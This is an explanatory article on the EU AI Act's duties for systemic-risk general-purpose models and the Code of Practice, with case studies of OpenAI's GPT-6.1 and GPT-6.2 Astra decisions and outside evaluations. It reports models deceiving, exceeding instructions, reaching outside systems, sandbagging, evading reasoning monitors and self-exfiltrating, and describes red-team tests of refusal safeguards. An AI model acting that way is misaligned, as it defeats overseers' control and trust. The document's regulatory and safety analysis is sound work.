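# Audits, Risk Assessments and Incident Reports: What the EU AI Act Requires of the Largest General-Purpose AI Providers

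## Which providers owe which duties

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and sets duties according to their use. A biometric identification tool, for example, carries heavier duties than a spam filter. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) covers general-purpose AI models, which one company trains and many others build into their products. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

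Chapter V sets two tiers of duties. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must meet documentation and copyright duties. A much smaller group, whose models are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### General-purpose models and their providers

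Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Large language models meet this definition, unlike chess engines. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) includes the drafters' typical example, a large generative model that produces text, audio, images or video.

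Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) provide a rule of thumb, which the Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit in which developers count the computation used in training. That is roughly enough to train a one-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, on a large dataset. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

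The duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers outside the EU on the same terms as those inside it, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text.

Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of business, and the European Commission interprets this broadly. It includes offering the model as a download or through a cloud service, a programming interface or an app. Internal use can also count if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer therefore cannot avoid Chapter V just by keeping a model off sale and running its own service on it. However, the definition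 in Article 3(63) excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Most companies that adapt someone else's model do not take on a provider's duties. The Commission considers a company that fine-tunes a model to be a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the company only has to document what it changed and the new data it used.

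### When a model poses systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that met it two years ago might not meet it now on the same evidence.

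The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as posing systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by technical tools such as benchmarks. To avoid a dispute over benchmarks for each model, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models. There is disagreement about how developers should count that total and how well it tracks danger, and the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes it out of date.

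The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, the Act's group of expert advisers. An annex lists the criteria. Those that Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces from the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. A provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

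Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission promptly, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model crosses the compute threshold or the provider knows that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the two-week period can begin before the model is finished.

In the notification, the provider may argue that the model, despite its training computation, lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the European Commission rejects this argument, it says the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If it accepts the argument, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. A provider that contests its classification would therefore be unwise to delay safety testing while it waits. Article 52(6), which Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* summarises, also requires the Commission to publish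 a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

### The two tiers of duties

The table lists the duties of all providers (from the European Commission's *Article 53*) and the additional duties for providers of systemic-risk models (from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). The last column shows whether a provider is exempt from the duty if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public.

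| Who owes it | Duty | Provision | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All providers | Keep technical documentation on the model, its training and testing, and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request | Article 53(1)(a) | Yes |
| All providers | Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits | Article 53(1)(b) | Yes |
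| All providers | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting rights holders' opt-outs | Article 53(1)(c) | No |
| All providers | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content | Article 53(1)(d) | No |
| All providers based outside the EU | Appoint an authorised representative in the EU | Article 54 | Yes |
| Systemic-risk providers, in addition | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Article 52 | No |
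| Systemic-risk providers, in addition | Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing | Article 55(1)(a) | No |
| Systemic-risk providers, in addition | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources | Article 55(1)(b) | No |
| Systemic-risk providers, in addition | Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay | Article 55(1)(c) | No |
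| Systemic-risk providers, in addition | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Article 55(1)(d) | No |

The open-source exemption no longer applies once a model poses systemic risk. The provider then owes every duty in the table that fits its situation, including the documentation duties it would otherwise not owe under an open licence.

Article 53 mostly requires documentation. A provider in the lower tier has to record the results of its evaluations, but the article does not prescribe any particular safety test. Article 55 requires action, including assessing the risks from a model's development, release and use. Article 55(1)(a) specifically mentions adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave so that the provider finds weaknesses before someone else does. Recital 114, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, applies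 these duties whether the provider offers the model on its own or embeds it in a system.

The summary of training content is the only item in the table that providers must publish. They give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, and send incident reports to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. Article 78 requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets.

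### Audits and evaluations

Article 55 does not require a third-party audit or any other outside check. Its four duties all fall on the provider, which must evaluate the model, assess the risks, report incidents and secure the system. The phrase "state of the art" in Article 55(1)(a) describes an evaluation's protocols and tools and leaves open who uses them, so it would be a stretch to argue that it now includes testing by outsiders.

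The omission also looks deliberate, because EU legislators write outside checks into law when they want them. Some high-risk AI systems must pass a conformity assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, left Article 55 unchanged but contains two more examples of outside checks. Recital 32 refers to the audits that very large online platforms undergo under the Digital Services Act, and the new Article 75a(7) allows the AI Office to appoint "independent external experts and auditors" when it supervises certain AI systems.

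Public debate often conflates checks that differ in who does them and what they examine. If a model might be able to break into a company's computer network, the provider's own staff can test it on a simulated network and record how far it gets. This is the provider's own assessment, which Article 55 requires. In an external evaluation, the provider gives an independent laboratory access to the model, and the laboratory runs its own attacks. This tests the same capability with less of a conflict of interest, though the provider may still choose the laboratory and decide how much it sees.

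An auditor checks whether the company met stated requirements, such as the duties in Article 55 or the company's own safety policy. This includes checking whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether someone with authority read the results before release, and whether the incident log is complete. The audit ends in a formal opinion. The auditor may never use the model, and a provider can pass an audit even if its model does badly on a dangerous-capability test, or fail one even if the model does well.

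The Commission's AI Office can also obtain access to a model and test it, which is one of several enforcement powers that the law firm WSGR lists. In such an evaluation, a public authority gathers the evidence, and the provider does not choose the examiner. But the Commission may decide whether to use this power, and no provider has to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

### The Code of Practice

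Article 55 does not define an "adequate" level of cybersecurity or explain how much risk assessment is enough. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in such detail. Independent experts drafted one for general-purpose models in a process open to companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three separately authored chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to the few providers with systemic-risk models. It goes beyond the wording of Article 55 in places, most importantly by adding external evaluation.

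Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign still owes the same duties, because the Code is only one way of proving compliance with the Act. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears. Those that don't must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the European Commission judges whether those means are good enough. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of intent to adhere to the Code, and the Commission promises signatories streamlined compliance in return.

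Complying with the Code does not give a provider the "presumption of conformity" that complying with a harmonised standard would. Under that presumption, regulators start from the assumption that the provider has met the duties the standard covers. Recital 41 of the amending regulation states this difference outright and describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". It adds that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have both assessed this Code as adequate. A signatory that follows the Code faithfully therefore has a strong argument that it complies with its duties, but the Commission remains free to disagree.

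Euronews (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. An earlier version of the European Commission's list has 28 names. The current version has 21, including Anthropic. It omits eight of the earlier names and adds one. The omitted names include Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, but none of the large developers.

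xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but as Euronews pointed out, the Act applies to it regardless. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the signatories either. If any of these companies places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it owes the same four duties as Google or OpenAI, and the Commission has to judge its compliance without the Code as a common standard.

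### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could investigate breaches, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For that first year only, the AI Office promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment in it.

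Under Article 111(3), a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The transition period applies to each model separately, so one company may have a new model under the full duties and an older one still in transition. WSGR therefore advises providers to confirm which of their models the requirements already cover and to document how they decided.

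The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before enforcement began. It postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 where the AI system is part of a regulated product, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the regulation did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and the text in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, confirms this. Articles 51 to 55 are unchanged, as are Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, and the provisions that set the 2025 and 2027 dates.

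The amendment changes only one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6). The Commission could previously approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. The European Parliament and Council removed that power because they considered it unnecessary for a document with so little legal force. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its view of the code's adequacy.

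Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the procedure for formal approval no longer exists. Recital 41 suggests the sensible reading, that a published finding of adequacy now takes the place of approval. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind as articles do, so a company in a dispute with the Commission could still try to base an argument on the word "approved".

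The amendment also makes two smaller changes that affect model providers. A new Article 4a lets them process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, where they need it to detect and correct bias. Article 75 now makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying model. A company that trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it will usually answer to the AI Office for both, but under different articles. The new provisions on inspections and auditors apply to the chatbot, not the model.

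## Risk assessment: the release decisions on GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The Code turns Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks into a procedure. Two decisions by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, show how this procedure relates to company practice. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found high levels of deception. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, although it rates that model's hacking ability at the top of its own scale.

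### The Safety and Security Framework

The procedure starts with a company-wide document. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires each signatory to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company will assess systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them. The framework must define levels of risk, called tiers, describe the safeguards the company would need at each, and explain how the company divides responsibility for the work.

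In the Framework, the signatory must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the signatory must state its assumptions. A company that expects to reach a new tier in six months therefore has to tell the AI Office, and it has little excuse if its safeguards are not ready in time.

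Signatories must review the Framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or they are not following it. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involves another company's similar model. In the review, the company assesses whether the Framework suits the models it expects to have over the next 12 months. The review also resembles an internal audit, because the company must record each time it departed from the Framework, explain why, and plan a remedy if it might do so again.

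### Identifying the risks

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can reuse earlier work that still applies. During training and after release, it also runs lighter checks, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses in advance. One trigger might be a certain amount of training computation.

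The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** The model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack or accident more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
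- **Cyber offence:** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Signatories must also look for other risks, such as major accidents, environmental damage and concentration of power. These count only if they fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, which also requires that the effects can spread at scale.

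For every systemic risk, the signatory then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Under the Code, the signatory can choose how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both the number and the detail are "appropriate". A cyber scenario might describe a criminal group that uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, break in and demand a ransom. Working through the steps helps the signatory decide what to test, such as whether the model can find such flaws and whether its safeguards would block the group's requests.

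### Testing the model

A model can have a dangerous capability and still score low on a test for it. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code therefore requires testers to draw out the model's full abilities, with at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario would have. They must also try to defeat the safeguards, for example by tricking the model into answering requests it should refuse.

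Testing teams need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since otherwise they would mostly measure how often it refuses. They also need enough computing power, staff and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. With some exceptions, independent outside evaluators must test the model too.

The signatory combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number, a label such as "moderate", or a pairing such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Allowing labels is realistic because nobody has good statistics on AI-assisted pandemics, but it makes one company's estimates hard to compare with another's.

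### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company judges these findings against the tiers in its Framework. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of what a model can do. They may also take account of a model's propensities (what it tends to do). At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current level. A company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but it can use different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit those risks.

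The company must also leave a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins when a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, and a model does so in testing after one small hint. Recording only that the model fell short is not enough, because better tools might soon make the hint unnecessary and the testers might have missed a more effective approach. The margin must also allow for safeguards that fail or are bypassed by attackers.

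Reaching a tier doesn't automatically prevent release, but it changes which safeguards the company needs. The company could filter dangerous material out of the training data, block certain requests, or limit access to vetted users. It must also protect the model from theft, at minimum by insiders and by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code's definition of insiders includes AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

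Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the remaining risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from the market, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a company that judges a model too risky to release must also consider whether to keep training it or using it internally.

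### The Model Report and the deadlines

The Model Report is the company's case for releasing a particular model. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin the company applied, and which foreseeable changes would undermine the argument. It includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only the runs that support its conclusion. The report also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

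The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code gives these deadlines:

| Document | Deadline for the signatory |
|---|---|
| First Framework | Approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market |
| Framework review | Every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the Framework or the company's adherence to it |
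| Copy of the Framework or an update for the AI Office | Within five business days of approval |
| First Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Model Report update after a deliberate change to the model | Complete it before the changed model goes on the market |
| Model Report update after an incident or other new evidence that undermines the case for release | Within a reasonable time |
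| Regular Model Report update for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Copy of an updated Model Report for the AI Office | Within five business days of approval |

Including the two weeks allowed for notification, a new provider has at most six weeks to approve its Framework. The company can submit its first Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. Even then, it must promptly submit an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

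The AI Office receives both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in a Model Report. Signatories must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI published its summary in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of the company's systemic-risk models in the EU and makes that subsidiary's board responsible for overseeing the risks. The summary defines three tiers for three of the four specified risks:

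| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help comparable to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
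| CBRN | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade many forms of detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

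OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it calls an "exploratory" area. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right, since the harm depends heavily on who uses the model and how widely they can spread its output. However, the Code allows alternatives to tiers only for risks outside the four specified ones. It also requires an estimate of probability and severity for every identified risk, and OpenAI currently makes such estimates only for the other three specified risks. The published approach therefore appears to fall short of the Code on this risk, though the full Framework that OpenAI owes the AI Office could contain more.

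OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. Its public risk assessments use that framework's older scale of "High" and "Critical" levels, not the three tiers, so readers have to translate between the two scales themselves.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, the then unreleased predecessor of the shelved model. A safety margin should work this way, and the Frontier Governance Framework describes the same practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when testing cannot rule that out.

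eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened its security and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. An unreleased model had also reached outside systems during a security test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was its first to reach the Critical level. It had planned to give its testers the most advanced hacking capabilities first and expand access for defensive work later. The Code suggests this kind of staged access as one safeguard.

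GPT-6.1 Astra was due to follow in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI expected it to be much better at completing tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that it had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

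These findings fit the Code's description of loss of control, which lists deception and misalignment with human intent among the possible causes. They would not necessarily have moved the model into a higher tier, because OpenAI's tiers mostly describe what a model can do. A model that rarely deceives its users is much safer than one that does so regularly, even if both have the same ability to deceive. The Code lets companies include propensities in their tiers, and this case is a good argument for doing so.

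Holding back a model is also the first response that Measure 4.2 lists for an unacceptable risk. But OpenAI based its explanation on its own safety bar, not the Code, so the case is weak evidence that the Code changes what companies do. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to avoid selling an agent that ignores instructions and misleads its customers.

The Code does little to help outsiders check the decision. A Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so OpenAI did not have to submit one for GPT-6.1 after shelving it. To judge whether OpenAI followed Measure 4.2, the AI Office would need to know how the model scored, what the threshold was, and whether the company kept training the model or using it internally. The Code requires signatories to keep a record of key risk decisions and provide it on request, so the AI Office could ask for OpenAI's record.

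OpenAI has begun to extend its procedures to earlier stages of development. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls this an aspiration. The justification in a Model Report serves a similar purpose at release.

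In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for research, internal use and release. Models in training have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before employees can use it and another before release. These controls match the Code's principle that companies should manage risk throughout a model's life. They also go further than the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers internally used models only "in some cases".

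### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the public safety document for both, covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to help develop more capable AI). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, while only Astra is rated High for self-improvement.

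A system card resembles a Model Report but does not replace one. The table compares what OpenAI has published with what the AI Office, but not the public, is entitled to see under the Code.

| Step in the Code | What OpenAI has published | What the AI Office is also entitled to see |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Summary with tiers for three of the four specified risks | The full document, including safeguards for each tier and forecasts of when models will reach new ones |
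| Risk identification and scenarios | Four risk categories in the summary, and threat modelling in the system card | How OpenAI identified the risks, and the results of its risk modelling for each |
| Evaluations | Assessments in three capability areas, plus alignment tests | All relevant results, with random samples of inputs and outputs and, on request, more of them |
| Acceptance decision | High and Critical ratings, and a general account of how OpenAI weighs remaining risk | The detailed justification, the safety margin and the conditions that would invalidate the argument |
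| Safeguards | Descriptions in the system card | A full list of safeguards, with their limitations |
| Future development | General statements about safety plans | Plans for developing the model over the next six months |

The system card's three capability areas leave out harmful manipulation. They also leave out nuclear and radiological risks, although the Code groups these with biological and chemical ones. OpenAI argues that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and that the materials are hard to obtain. The Code, however, allows substitute tests for classified subjects.

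The biological assessment has the most detailed outside evidence. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, covers several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. On a test of practical virology knowledge, an early version scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts and roughly 58% for GPT-6 Astra. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two other biology tests. SecureBio concluded that the model showed no distinct step up in biological capability.

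The safeguards were a bigger problem. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers that block them. SecureBio switched off the classifiers and asked for help in evading the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

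With the classifiers on, every version blocked all the requests, so ordinary users probably couldn't have gotten this help even without the fix. But attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. The episode shows why the Code requires companies to test safeguards as well as capabilities, and why it is useful to test early enough for the company to act on the results.

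SecureBio had 15 weekdays between receiving access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November. It received the near-final versions only on 6 November, and OpenAI released the model two business days after the final report. The Code gives 20 business days as an example, not a fixed minimum, and SecureBio already had its benchmarks ready, but OpenAI would still need to explain why a shorter period was appropriate.

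Alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, matters most for comparing the two decisions, because deception was one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has a section on deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its scores are weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers. A convincing Model Report would have to allow for this in its safety margin, because the Code specifically requires companies to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations.

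If OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra in the EU from the day of its release, its Model Report was due on 17 November, or around 8 December if the AI Office allowed the full delay. A regular update would then be due in May 2027, but only if the model is still among OpenAI's most capable on the market. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a newer model may well replace it before then.

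OpenAI also describes the exceptions to this rule more loosely than the Code does. The Code waives the six-month update if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the capabilities "have not materially changed". If a model became more deceptive without becoming more capable, which is no longer a remote possibility after GPT-6.1, it would need an update under the Code but not under OpenAI's wording.

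### Providers set their own tiers

The main objection to the Code's procedure is that the company being assessed makes most of the important choices. It defines the tiers, chooses the scenarios, estimates the risks and decides what is acceptable. The Code sets no maximum acceptable probability of disaster, so a company with lenient criteria can follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

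The drafters have not answered this objection directly. In the statement accompanying the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, the chairs do not discuss who should set the tiers. They mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

Letting companies set their own tiers is partly defensible. They must make the tiers measurable, justify them and show them to the AI Office, so the Commission can challenge a weak standard. Fixed tiers would also have become outdated, because the Code took nine months to draft and its drafters could hardly have anticipated how quickly hacking capabilities would improve in 2026. The Code also requires Frameworks to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. But it defines best practice as whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as best,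 so the standard still starts from the companies' own practices.

OpenAI's description of the Critical level closely resembles Tier 3 for cyber offence, the highest tier in its published Framework. If the two are equivalent, GPT-6 Astra had already reached the top tier by September, and GPT-6.2 Astra is there too. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth and describe its safeguards. It may already have done so in the version it gives the AI Office, especially as eWeek reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

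This requirement limits a company's freedom, because the company must define a further tier once its models reach the top of the scale. But the company still decides how far beyond its current models that tier is. It could define a fourth tier so extreme that no model would reach it for years, and the only check would be whether the AI Office found the justification convincing.

An outside standard would make that judgement easier. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible model. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and who is responsible for doing so. The study predates OpenAI's current Framework and did not assess the frameworks against the Code, but the AI Office could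 use a similar method to compare what signatories send it.

In a policy statement, OpenAI itself called for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. The Commission could pursue this when it revises the Code. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, so the first would fall in mid-2027. Common tiers for hacking would be a sensible start, since OpenAI already rates several of its models Critical in that area.

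## External evaluation: METR's reviews of Anthropic

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were an external evaluation, the closest equivalent to a third-party audit in the EU rules for general-purpose models. The Code requires such evaluations, while Recital 114 of the Act mentions "independent external testing" only "as appropriate".

Companies also bring in outside evaluators voluntarily. From August to October 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR saw more internal data than outside evaluators usually do, but Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of the published report.

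### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model, in addition to running their own tests. The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so a company might need biologists for one risk and professional hackers for another.

To qualify under the text by Samwald and colleagues, evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential business information they see. Appendix 3.4 lists indicative qualifications for all testing teams, such as a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so virologists who have never tested a language model would need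 colleagues who have.

The company must give outside evaluators the same resources as its own testers. All testers should get enough time, computing power and a version of the model without safeguards. Their access can also include the model's raw reasoning and its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). Evaluators should also receive relevant training data, the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) and earlier test results. All of this applies only "as appropriate" to the risk and the method, a condition that is open to interpretation.

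The company may not store or analyse what evaluators type into the model, or the model's responses, without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could train its next model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean very little.

The company includes any available evaluators' reports in its Model Report, and the Code lets evaluators control the publication of their own findings. After release, the company must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model so that testing can continue.

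### The two exceptions

A company can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that has already gone through the full assessment and whose Model Report has been delivered to the AI Office. It can also be any model placed on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, if the company knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

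The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. And the company must not know of any other difference, such as in safeguards, that would make the new model more dangerous.

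This exception suits smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model. A new flagship will usually fail the benchmark condition, though sometimes only narrowly. GPT-6.2 Astra improved only slightly on its predecessor in SecureBio's virology test, so OpenAI could have tried to argue that the increase was minor. That would have been a bad idea, because SecureBio's testing found that the model would help evade DNA screening.

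The exception also has a gap, because a new model can avoid external evaluation by being compared with a reference model from before July 2025 that no outsider ever evaluated.

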